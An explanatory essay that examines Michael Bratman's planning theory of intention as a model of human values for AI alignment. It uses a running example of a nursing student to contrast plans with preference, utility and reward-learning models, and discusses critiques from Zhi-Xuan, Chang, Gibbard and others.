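# The planning theory of intention as a model of human values for AI

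## What is the difference between describing a person by preferences and by plans?

The philosopher Michael Bratman set out the planning theory of intention, an account of human agency, in the 1980s. It holds that people settle on plans, leave many of the details open, and reason from what they have settled. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value, mostly describe people by their preferences, which they sum up in a number for a machine to maximise.

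Suppose Ana intends to take a nursing exam in June and has given up her Thursday shift to study that evening. One Thursday she feels like going to a concert instead. A description of her preferences and a description of her plans may both fit what she does that night, but they would give an AI different information to use when helping her next week.

### Preferences, utility and reward

A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Ana might prefer the concert to an evening studying anatomy because she loves the band or because she is sick of anatomy, and her preference would be the same either way.

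A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, such as being able to compare any two options and never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Where outcomes are uncertain, such a person chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, though she need not actually calculate it.

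Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, spreads the number over a series of steps in time. It usually models a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a number. For Ana, the state might include the date and how much anatomy she knows. Her actions are studying and going out, and the probabilities describe how much of an evening's reading she is likely to remember. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the program searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

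The worth of a history is therefore a sum:

U(h) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)

Here h is a history of n steps, and R(s₁, a₁) is the reward for taking action a₁ in state s₁. If ten evenings of study score −1 each, because Ana finds them tiring, and passing the exam scores 30, the history in which she studies ten times and passes is worth 20. Many versions also discount the future, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) does, by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, usually below 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9 per week, passing in ten weeks counts for about 10.5 today instead of 30, and the whole history is worth about 4.

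The reward in this sum is Markovian, meaning it depends on the current state and action, not on how Ana got there. If something in her past still matters, such as a plan she has already started, the state has to include it.

Real people do not always pick the option with the highest expected utility. The commonest way to allow for this is Boltzmann choice, which borrows its form from a distribution in physics:

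P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability of choosing option c is proportional to the exponential of β times the expected utility of c, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose that for Ana, studying tonight has an expected utility of 2 and going to the concert has an expected utility of 1. With β = 1, the two exponentials are about 7.4 and 2.7, so she studies with a probability of 73%. With β = 3 the probability is 95%, and with β = 0 it is 50%. When there are two options, only the difference between their utilities matters, as the derivation in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows, so utilities of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%.

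### Learning rewards from what people do

The Boltzmann formula can also be used to infer utilities from choices. Suppose an observer takes β to be 1 and thinks it equally likely that Ana values study at 2 and concerts at 1, or study at 1 and concerts at 2. Then she goes to a concert. That choice had a probability of 27% if study is worth more to her and 73% if concerts are, so by Bayes' rule the observer should be 73% confident that concerts are worth more. If she goes to a second concert on another Thursday, that confidence should rise to 88%.

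Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the same on a larger scale, inferring a whole reward function from observed behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of human feedback can be interpreted this way. They treat a person's demonstration of a task to a robot as a Boltzmann choice from all the courses of action she could have shown. When she compares two of the robot's attempts, she is choosing between those two. Switching the robot off is also a choice, since she could have left it running. In every case the learner assumes that she is approximately maximising a reward, and infers a reward that would make her choice likely.

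Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on comparisons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, report that most providers of language models depend heavily on it. People choose between two answers, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and that model's score serves as the reward for training the chatbot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that a comparison does not show why someone preferred an answer, or how strongly. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to weigh helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the training reduced their judgments to a single reward signal.

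In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far the field equates values with preferences. They read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 82% used preferences to represent values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. Many used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. The choice of sample makes this result more likely, because it consists of papers that cite four well-known works, three of them on training with human feedback. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, compared with 84% on whether it used utility maximisation. Still, these papers are among the most cited in the field, and they explain much more about what people choose than about what they are trying to do.

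### What each description records about Ana

Describing a person by plans requires three more terms. A desire is a state of wanting something. It can conflict with other desires, and by itself it doesn't settle what the person will do. An intention is a state of having settled on doing something, and it guides later action and reasoning. A plan is a structure of intentions, usually incomplete, in which some are means to others. Ana's plan has the exam as its goal, Thursday study as a means to it, and keeping Thursday free as a means to studying. The plan also has gaps. For example, she may not have decided what to revise in May or how to get to the exam hall.

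| What happens | Record in preferences | Record in plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives up her Thursday shift | She ranks a free Thursday above a shift's pay | She has taken a step towards studying, which is a step towards the exam |
| She feels like going to the concert | The concert has gained in utility, at least for tonight | She has a desire that conflicts with an intention; the intention stands |
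| She stays in and studies | She ranked study above the concert after all | She carried out the plan |
| She goes to the concert | She ranked the concert above study, or chose badly by chance | She dropped the plan, made an exception to it, or lapsed from it |

The two descriptions differ most in the bottom row. An observer using the Boltzmann formula would take Ana's night at the concert as evidence that she cares less about studying than it seemed. On the plan description, she may care less, or she may have had a lapse and still intend to take the exam, though she is now an evening behind. An assistant that thought she had lost interest would suggest more concerts, while one that thought she had lapsed might look for a free hour on Sunday for her to study.

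The links between means and ends also matter when circumstances change. If the college cancels the June exam, someone who knows that Ana studies on Thursdays in order to pass it can infer that she no longer has that reason to study and may want her shift back. Someone who knows only that she ranks study above concerts and free Thursdays above pay can't infer this.

Preferences can describe Ana too. A utility function over whole histories can give a low number to any history in which she sacrifices her shift and then fails because she hasn't studied, and someone who maximised that function would stay in on most Thursdays. It could also give different numbers to histories with and without an exam. But someone has to set or learn those numbers, and they would know which to choose from knowing that she does one thing for the sake of another.

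### Where the proposal for AI comes from

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a researcher who builds computer models of how people plan, suggested that AI researchers take up Bratman's theory in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. Zhi-Xuan was responding to a post about agents that plan in layers, from "get groceries" down to the movement of single muscles, and argued that AI models of human intention are very important to the extent that intentions are the reasons people cite for what they do. Zhi-Xuan also announced a project to model people as layered planners and infer their goals and sub-goals from their actions. The post's writer asked whether such inference was practical, and Zhi-Xuan replied that the question was open (*All of xuan's Comments + Replies*). One reason for optimism was that people from similar cultures start with similar expectations about one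 another's goals.

On the same page, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Zhi-Xuan's worries about reward. Shah took the complaint to be that reward functions are expressive enough in principle but may fail in practice, and are a poor framework for thought because they put too little emphasis on things like logic and layered planning. He broadly agreed, so long as the aim is to learn human values explicitly. But he argued that if a system instead learns what people want by training on huge amounts of text, as GPT-3 did, reward only has to encourage the right outputs, and the system can form whatever concepts it needs. This reply is serious, and stronger now than when Shah made it, because current language models have clearly learned what studying for an exam involves. However, general knowledge of exams does not determine what an assistant should conclude about Ana when she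 buys a concert ticket. For that, the assistant still needs some view, explicit or not, of what her choices are evidence of.

The fuller statement came from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They use the word "preferentist" for an approach to alignment built from four theses:

1. Human behaviour is well described as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
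2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their preferences in aggregate.

They call these a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. They argue against the cluster that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons, and that a model that leaves out those reasons is unlikely to predict what someone would endorse when given a new option. The reasons they list include desires, value judgments, and acts of will, such as the intention to pursue a particular career. Ana's exam would be a reason of this last kind.

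Zhi-Xuan and colleagues bring up plans when they discuss the word "reward". Researchers use it to mean, among other things, how desirable a state is in itself, a biological signal that drives learning, and a marker of the goal. As a result, they say, the field groups preferences, goals, intents, desires and values under "reward", although better-suited formalisms exist. The one they name for intentions is partial plans, as Bratman described them.

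That is a brief remark in a long article, which is not a defence of the planning theory. The article models human decisions in three stages: people evaluate their options by several values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. For AI systems, it recommends the standards that suit their social role, such as those of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe their arguments as brief and their aim as a research agenda, so others have to make the case for plans in particular.

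Developers have begun to write values down in ordinary language, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not a solution. An instruction to be helpful does not determine what to do for a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam, since the answers would help her pass and a refusal would help her learn. The paper also objects that a preference ranking cannot easily represent that someone looks after her health in order to be there for her children, which is close to the point about Ana's Thursdays. It calls for a structured model of values in place of both rankings and written instructions, and plans are one possible source of that structure.

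This literature uses "intention" in several senses. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that it can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and that people can easily reconstruct an intention after something has gone wrong. In Bratman's narrower sense, Ana already intended to study on Thursdays before the concert came up, and she could have said so to anyone who asked.

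### Three separate claims

Someone who says that AI should model people by their plans may be claiming any of three things.

One claim is that plans describe people better than preferences do. This is a claim about psychology, and evidence can count against it. For example, if Ana studied only on evenings when she felt like it, mentioning her plan to study would add nothing to a record of her moods.

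Even if plans describe people correctly, a machine may not be able to learn them. An observer who sees only that Ana dropped a shift and borrowed an anatomy book has to guess that she is preparing for an exam, and many other plans would begin the same way.

The last claim is that plans deserve respect, so on the night of the concert an assistant should give some weight to what Ana decided in advance, as well as to what she wants now. Describing or inferring her plans, however accurately, would not establish this, because an assistant might know all about the exam and still be right to book the ticket.

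## What is an intention, according to the planning theory?

Many philosophers before Bratman thought there was nothing more to a person's intentions than her desires and beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Donald Davidson held in his early work that talk of someone's intention in acting does not refer to a state of mind. On this view, if Ana reads an anatomy book with the intention of passing her exam, this means only that she wants to pass, believes reading will help, and is reading because of this desire and belief.

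The account fits actions already under way, but people also intend things they have not begun. In March, Ana may intend to take the exam in June before she has bought a book or talked to her manager, so there is no action yet for her desire and belief to explain. Davidson later accepted that such intentions exist. Robert Audi's version covers them. In his version, to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it and to have a suitable desire that guides one towards it. Wayne Davis objected that the belief and the desire might be unrelated. Ana could want to take the exam but expect to take it only because her employer is going to make her.

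### What desires and beliefs leave open

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that people settle questions that their desires and beliefs leave open, such as which of several options to choose when all seem equally attractive. Suppose Ana could study on Tuesday or Thursday evenings, neither has any advantage, and she picks Thursdays. She thinks no better of Thursdays than before, but she now turns down invitations for that evening and accepts them for Tuesdays.

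A record of how much she values each evening would not show the change. With equal utilities, the Boltzmann formula gives her a 50% chance of choosing Thursday each week, so the chance of her choosing it ten weeks running is 1 in 1,024. A modeller could correct this by adding her earlier choice to the state, but that would amount to recording that she had settled the matter.

Davidson's later theory identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty that Bratman found with this. If the judgement is that the action is better than any alternative, Ana can't intend to study on Thursdays, because Tuesdays are just as good. If it is only that the action is no worse than any alternative, she can make that judgement about both evenings, and the theory would let her intend both while knowing that she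 has time for only one. People can also intend something other than what they judge best, like a smoker who concludes that she ought to quit but decides to carry on.

These cases don't rule out that some combination of desires and beliefs could amount to an intention. Bratman calls the 1984 paper's argument indirect: if a theory that treats intentions as a distinct state of mind is plausible, that counts against reducing them to anything else. And Ana does gain one new belief when she picks Thursday, that she will study then. The chief rival to Bratman's theory starts from that belief.

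### Commitment and partial plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) holds that an intention involves a commitment with two sides, one concerning conduct and the other reasoning. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, explains them by comparing intention with desire. Someone may want to see a film tonight, know that the local cinema is showing it, and still want to see it when the time comes, yet stay home with a novel without anything being wrong with her desire. If she had intended to see the film, and nothing interfered, she would normally at least have tried to go. She would also have started thinking about how to get there and, unless something relevant changed, treated the question of whether to go as settled, whereas with only the desire she could have kept debating it all evening.

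Plans are partial, and people fill the gaps as the time for each decision approaches. Plans are also hierarchical, with means below ends, so Ana can move her studying to Sundays without reconsidering the exam. People don't have to plan every movement, and the level of detail in their plans suits their skills. In the 1984 paper, a skilled basketball player intends to take a jump shot but doesn't intend to stop on the left foot, even though the player knows that the shot requires it.

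In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman uses the example of a flight home on Sunday evening to show how an unfinished plan guides reasoning. The traveller intends to fly and so needs a means of getting from the hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would work, but the traveller also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, and this intention filters the limousine out. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting. The traveller weighs speed and convenience against cost, as a theory of desires and beliefs would predict, but only after the plan has determined which options to weigh.

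An intention's third role is to control what a person does when the time comes to act. She keeps track of whether she is succeeding and adjusts if she isn't. If Ana discovers that her borrowed anatomy book is out of date, she looks for a newer one. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, credit Bratman with identifying three such roles and analyse them in a formal theory meant for artificial agents as well as people.

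### The norms of planning

Plans can only do these jobs if they fit together and last. Under the norm Bratman calls strong consistency, it must be possible for all of a person's plans to succeed while all her beliefs are true. Desires do not have to meet this standard. Ana can rationally want to study on Thursday and want to go to the concert, knowing that she can't do both, but it would be irrational for her to intend to do both. Her plans must also be consistent with her beliefs. A plan to take the seven o'clock bus to the exam hall contains no contradiction, but it is no use to someone who believes that the first bus leaves at eight.

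Means-end coherence requires a person to fill in her plan as far as she believes she now needs to. Suppose Ana intends to take an exam and knows that registration closes on 1 May. In March she can leave registration for later. By the end of April she has to intend to register or stop intending to take the exam. On Bratman's later reading, the norm rules out intending to take the exam without intending to register, but it doesn't determine which of the two she should change.

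The norm of stability requires intentions to resist reconsideration. Bratman describes someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Davidson had compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given what one knows so far, which suggests that new information should reopen the question. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading, because reconsidering takes time and other plans by then depend on the original one.

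Suppose Ana hears that the library has quieter rooms on Tuesdays. Moving her study evening from Thursday to Tuesday would bring a benefit of 2, but the effort of rearranging her shifts and lifts home would outweigh it at 3. She would choose Tuesday if she were starting from scratch, but it is still reasonable for her to carry on with Thursday. She can't make this calculation every time, because calculating is part of the effort she is trying to avoid. Bratman argues that people rely on habits that determine when they reconsider, and that a habit is reasonable if it serves their rational desires well enough in the long run. Whatever her habits, though, Ana can't rationally go on intending to take her exam if the college cancels it.

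Alonso doubts that intentions are this stable in themselves. Someone doodling in a café for no reason will stop as soon as a pleasant neighbour comes in. If she is doodling to avoid the attention of an unpleasant neighbour, she will keep doodling even when her husband asks her to leave. She intends to doodle in both cases, so the extra firmness must come from her reason for doing it. If that is right, an observer would need to know why Ana is taking the exam, as well as what she intends, to predict how firmly she will stick to it.

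### Why people plan at all

People could wait and decide everything at the last moment. Bratman gives two main reasons why they don't.

One reason to decide in advance is that thinking takes time and effort. If Ana had three ways of spending each of ten Thursdays, she would have 59,049 possible sequences to compare, and she might have only ten minutes to do so on a Thursday after work. If she decides in March, when she has time to think, she can follow that decision on evenings when she doesn't. Deciding in advance also protects her from making the choice when her judgement is distorted, such as in the hour before a concert.

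The other reason is that plans let Ana coordinate with other people and with herself at other times. Reading the first half of the syllabus does her little good unless she is going to read the second half. Her manager has to find someone to cover the shift, and can do so only if her plan is likely to stay the same. Because these benefits don't depend on what she is trying to achieve, Bratman calls the ability to plan a kind of universal means.

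Both arguments justify the norms by what people gain from following them. Bratman doesn't claim that forming an intention gives someone an additional reason to act on it, so a way of reasoning that is beneficial overall may still require a bad decision in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "rational irrationality". Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny argue that there are no separate norms of planning. In their view, if Ana intends to take the exam and doesn't register, her only mistake is to neglect whatever reasons she had for taking it. Bratman has since added that consistency and coherence are part of governing one's own life, which is valuable apart from its results. That reply will not persuade someone who thinks Ana could govern her life just as well by responding to her reasons one at a time. The case for the norms is strongest for people who are short of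 time and have others relying on them, the people for whom Bratman first made it.

### The video game with two targets

What Bratman calls the Simple View is the seemingly obvious claim that anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do it. He argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that this view conflicts with strong consistency.

A player guides a missile towards a target in a video game. The game is difficult and she doubts she will succeed, but she is skilled and hits the target in the way she was trying to, so she has hit it intentionally. Next she plays two of these games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. She has still hit target 1 intentionally. In the final version, the two games are linked so that both shut down if both missiles are about to strike. She knows she can hit either target but not both, and there is a reward for hitting either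 one.

Playing both games is still sensible. If she has an independent 30% chance of winning with each hand, playing both gives her a 42% chance of the reward, even allowing for shutdowns, compared with 30% for playing only one.

Suppose she hits target 1. According to the Simple View, she must have intended to hit it. She was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so she must have intended to hit that as well. But she knew she could not hit both, so her intentions would have been inconsistent with her beliefs, and she would have been irrational. Since she was not irrational, the Simple View is false. She intended something else, such as to try for each target. Bratman says hitting target 1 was in the "motivational potential" of this intention, meaning she could do it intentionally while carrying out the intention.

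A defender of the Simple View might reply that she intentionally hit one of the two targets, but did not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. Bratman answers that she was guiding her left hand toward target 1 specifically, and stopped trying because she saw that she had hit it. A defender might also reply that inconsistent intentions are excusable when they are useful. But the benefit comes from trying for both targets, which she can do without intending to hit both.

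Hugh McCann's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is harder to answer. Bratman needs a second state of mind, a "guiding desire", which directs her efforts at target 1 without being an intention to hit it. It might be simpler to call this an intention and accept that the consistency norm has exceptions. On either account, though, an observer has to be careful when inferring people's plans from their actions. If Ana applies for two full-time jobs that start on the same day, she is not planning to work at both.

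### The two bombers

The 1987 book also distinguishes what people intend from what they only expect to cause. Its example, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, involves two pilots who each want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this a good deal and has concluded that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

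The two bombers would respond differently if the deaths didn't occur. Suppose the children leave the school the day before the raid. Terror Bomber's plan has failed, and he has to find out where they went or look for another target. Strategic Bomber can fly as planned, and is presumably relieved. Their intentions also filter options differently. If a colleague proposes an operation that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, it conflicts with Terror Bomber's plan but not with Strategic Bomber's. So the deaths have none of the three roles in Strategic Bomber's reasoning. He isn't looking for a way to cause them, doesn't need to rule out options that would prevent them, and won't change course if they don't happen.

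The 1984 paper has a milder example of the same kind. A marathon runner knows the race will wear down her shoes, but she neither looks for ways to wear them down nor monitors their condition as she runs. If the shoes are a family heirloom and she notices the damage on the way, Bratman would say she wears them down intentionally but doesn't intend to. People use the word "intentionally" partly to assign responsibility, and someone can be responsible for damage that was not part of her plan.

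According to the doctrine of double effect, a principle in Catholic moral philosophy, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the bomber case is too sparse to support this principle. If the two pilots have the same beliefs about what causes what, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children, and that unwarranted choice may be what makes him worse. This is a good objection to the moral principle, but Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology, where the distinction between means and side effects is useful in ordinary cases too. Ana expects that giving up her shift will leave the ward short-staffed. If her manager finds a replacement, her plan has not failed, and an assistant that had listed the staff shortage among her aims would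 have misunderstood her.

### Is an intention a kind of belief?

Cognitivists hold that intending to do something is, or at least involves, believing that one will do it. People usually express an intention by saying what they are going to do, and "I intend to go, but I may not" sounds odd. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* credits the point to Gilbert Harman and illustrates it with the joke about a man who isn't worried about retirement because he plans to win the lottery. He can't plan on winning unless he expects to win, though he can hope to.

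In Harman's later work, an intention is a belief about what one is doing or going to do that can guide and motivate action. Kieran Setiya holds a similar view. For David Velleman, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, because people want to understand what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect of themselves. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go furthest and identify intention with belief completely. "I am going to fail this exam" can be a prediction by someone who hasn't studied or a decision by someone who hopes to impress a love interest. In their view, both are beliefs, and the second is an intention because the person holds it on the grounds that failing would be worthwhile.

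This gives cognitivists a neat explanation of the norms. Beliefs ought to be consistent, so if intentions involve beliefs, intentions ought to be consistent too. Means-end coherence follows similarly. If Ana believes she will take the exam, and that she can't take it without registering, but doesn't believe she will register, she has missed an obvious consequence of her beliefs. The norms would then be as strict as those of logic, and would not depend on whether planning is useful.

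Bratman replies that people can intend to do things without believing they will do them. A cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" while riding, so he does not believe he will stop. Some cognitivists answer that he intends only to try. Setiya suggests that belief comes in degrees, and that forming the intention makes the cyclist more confident that he will stop. Marušić and Schwenkler say that the intention is itself partial, because it has an unspoken condition, such as "if I don't forget".

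Lowering the standard to a belief that one is more likely than not to succeed doesn't help. Suppose Ana gives herself a 60% chance of studying this Thursday and an independent 60% chance of studying next Thursday. Her chance of doing both is 36%, so by this standard she could intend each session but not both. As Bratman points out, intentions that can't combine into a larger plan are little use for coordination.

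Bratman also denies that cognitivism fully explains means-end coherence. Ana might believe that she will register because her sister always nags her into doing such things. Her beliefs would then be complete, but she would still lack the intention to register, which the norm requires. Velleman's version has the further problem that if people tend to do whatever they expect of themselves, someone who expects to trip over a step should feel some pull towards tripping.

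The bombers are also a test for cognitivism. Strategic Bomber believes that he will kill the children, and he took their deaths into account when he decided to bomb the plant, so cognitivism may seem to imply that he intends to kill them. Marušić and Schwenkler discuss a similar case, in which a woman flies to Paris knowing that the flight will contribute to global warming. They answer that her belief that she will fly belongs to an order of means and ends, whereas her belief about the warming is a prediction from evidence. This answer separates the two beliefs by their place in her plan, as Bratman does. So even if intentions are beliefs, an observer would need to know how her means and ends fit together to tell which of her beliefs were intentions.

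## Can plans account for what people value, and not only for what they mean to do?

Ana intends to buy milk on the way home, but she doesn't value buying milk. Even if we know the goal of a plan, we may not know what the person values, since people can be set on something trivial, like beating a brother at cards. A theory that describes people by their plans therefore needs a separate account of what it is to value something.

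Bratman gave a plan-based account of valuing in his essay "Valuing and the Will" (2000), collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007). The account relies on personal policies, which are general intentions that cover a kind of situation, such as never working on Sundays. Some personal policies concern deliberation itself and settle how much weight to give a consideration whenever it comes up. Bratman calls these self-governing policies. He holds that, in central cases, to value something is to have a personal policy of giving it weight in deliberation.

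Ana, for example, has a personal policy of putting patients before pay in decisions about work. The policy commits her to a way of choosing between jobs or shifts, but not to any particular one. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman names three features that a complete theory of human action has to cover: people reflect on their motives, they make plans, and they see themselves as agents who persist over time. Ana's policy involves all three because it is a plan, made for years ahead, about which of her motives should count.

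### How a personal policy differs from a weight

A utility function can also give weight to patients' welfare. Suppose that at the end of a shift Ana can stay with a frightened patient, which adds 2 units of patient welfare, or leave for an agency job, which adds 3 units of pay. Under her personal policy, a unit of patient welfare counts twice as much as a unit of pay, so staying scores 4 and leaving scores 3. She stays on five of ten such evenings.

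An observer using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would expect someone with a weight of 2 to stay about seven times. The weight that best fits an even split is 1.5, which makes the two options equal at 3. The observer would therefore conclude that Ana cares about patients with a weight of 1.5 and has made no mistake. On Bratman's account, she has fallen short of a standard she set herself. She might well ask a colleague to stop passing on the agency's calls, and an assistant that relied on the 1.5 would see no point in that request.

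A modeller could keep the weight at 2 and add a second term for temptation. But many combinations of weight and temptation would fit those ten evenings equally well, so the modeller would need other evidence of what Ana has settled on.

Personal policies also have to be consistent with one another, as other intentions do. If Ana also has a personal policy of putting her mother's care first, and her mother and the patient need her on the same evening, she may have to revise one of the policies. Two weights in a utility function can't conflict in this way, because the function just adds up the results. Ana's policy about patients applies only to work, so she isn't neglecting it if she never thinks about patients when choosing a flat. A utility function could match this by using different weights in different situations, if someone knew where to draw the boundaries.

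### Frankfurt's desires and Watson's judgements

Bratman also wanted to explain which of a person's conflicting motives represents what she really wants. Harry Frankfurt had answered this with higher-order desires, which are desires about other desires. For example, Ana wants the agency's money but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt thought people control themselves through such desires.

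Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are still only desires, so adding them to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". If Ana's desire for money conflicts with her desire not to act on it, why should the second have more authority than the first? Watson's own answer was that people express their own point of view through their evaluative judgements about what is good or worth doing.

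Bratman accepts the objection to Frankfurt, but he doesn't think judgements of value are enough. According to the review of *Structures of Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, people who love someone often value that person more than others whom they judge to be just as good. Judgement also doesn't always settle a choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young Frenchman who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The young man may conclude that both are worthwhile and still come to value one more, which for Bratman means settling on giving it more weight.

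Bratman explains why a personal policy has an authority that a desire lacks by appealing to John Locke's idea that psychological links make someone the same person over time. When people remember an experience, they remember it as their own. Similarly, when Ana intends to study on Thursday, she intends that she herself will do it. Desires can persist for years without linking a person's past and future in this way. Personal policies create many such links because they apply again and again, so Bratman thinks they have the best claim to represent where that person stands.

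The reviewer doubts that this works in every case. Suppose Ana has a personal policy of not treating her desire for revenge on a colleague as a reason. Bratman says this policy rules out reasoning from "I desire revenge" and also from "revenge is a justifying consideration". The reviewer replies that only the first thought is about her desire, so a policy about the desire wouldn't cover the second. The reviewer also describes a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more than that of her own child, yet gives her own child's welfare more weight. This seems rational, but Bratman's account doesn't explain why a personal policy that goes against one's own judgement isn't irrational. He could say that parents have special reasons to favour their children, but then those reasons, not the personal policy, would justify her.

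Economists use a version of Frankfurt's idea, preferences about preferences, to separate what people value from what they merely choose. Edelman and colleagues object that such fixes depend on judgements from outside the theory about which preferences are authentic. They point out that someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Replacing her preferences with personal policies does not solve this problem, since people can adopt policies under pressure too.

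### Gibbard's plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard explains the judgement that someone ought to do something as a plan for a contingency. If Ana thinks she ought to report a medication error, she plans to report it. She can't decide for a colleague who has made the same error, but she can plan what to do if she were in exactly that colleague's position. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), Gibbard distinguishes such judgements from merely picking an option. People first form preferences, which determine which options are okay. If more than one is okay, they just pick one, as Ana did with Thursdays.

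Bratman makes a psychological claim, that people have lasting intentions that organise their lives and that valuing is often one of them. Gibbard's claim is in metaethics, the study of what moral and other normative judgements are. He wants to explain how people can ask what they ought to do when no fact in the natural sciences could answer the question. Ana's plan for being in her colleague's position does not help her organise her own week, and she may never need it. The two kinds of plan also differ in cases of weak will, such as the smoker who carries on against her own judgement. If that judgement were an intention in Bratman's sense, she would intend both to quit and to carry on. Someone could therefore accept either theory without the other, and evidence that people stick to their plans would not show that Gibbard is right about "ought".

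### Chang on options that are on a par

Settled values do not always determine a choice. Suppose Ana could train as a midwife or as a mental health nurse, and neither seems better to her. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £200 a year for midwives would make midwifery the better option, but she finds that it doesn't. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses this small improvement test to show that two options can be unequal even though neither is better.

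In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, describes such options as "on a par". They are very different, and each is usually better in some respects, but overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value. Chang argues that people should not settle these choices by flipping a coin, at least on the basis of how the options compare. A coin would have been fine for choosing between Tuesdays and Thursdays. Wang disagrees about minor cases, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where picking arbitrarily seems entirely appropriate even if the cities aren't equal.

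Chang says people can respond to a hard choice by committing or by drifting. Her example in an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), is the choice between becoming a philosopher and becoming a lawyer. Someone who commits to philosophy gives herself a new reason to pursue it, so she has more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer. If she drifts into philosophy because it is the easiest thing to do, the two careers are still on a par.

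This goes further than Bratman, who doesn't claim that intentions create reasons. Chang thinks that to commit is to will something to be a reason, much as someone can stipulate what a word means, and she denies that commitment is a kind of intention or personal policy. On her view, Ana couldn't make a terrible career worthwhile by willing it, because people have this power only when their other reasons have run out. It is still unclear what willing involves beyond settling on an option and identifying with it. Wang agrees that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but describes this as moderating their desires, reconsidering their ends and rearranging their priorities, which Ana could do without creating a reason.

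Either way, a description of her plans can include a choice she hasn't made yet. She can intend to finish her training without having decided which branch of nursing to enter, and an assistant could record the branch as undecided until she chooses one.

### Two alleged mistakes in AI design

Chang applied her view to AI in a lecture at Oxford in February 2025. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports that she identified two mistaken assumptions about human values:

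1. A system can achieve an evaluative goal, such as finding the best candidate for a job, by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy across a wide range of circumstances.
2. When a system compares two options, one must be better or the two must be equal.

A hiring program that looks for CVs like those of current staff relies on the first assumption, and may mark down good applicants because they come from a different demographic group. Chang recommends small, specialised systems that work mainly with evaluative facts.

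Developers make the second assumption when they give each criterion a weight and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. The program then ranks candidates even when they are on a par. Chang would have the program flag these cases as hard choices and ask people to decide. Predicting their decision wouldn't be enough, because in her view people's values change only if they actually commit.

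Cherwell's interviewer suggested that such a system would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang replied by comparing the system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none of the choices is bad, the child becomes the person the parents wanted. This is a reason to leave such choices to Ana even if a machine would choose well.

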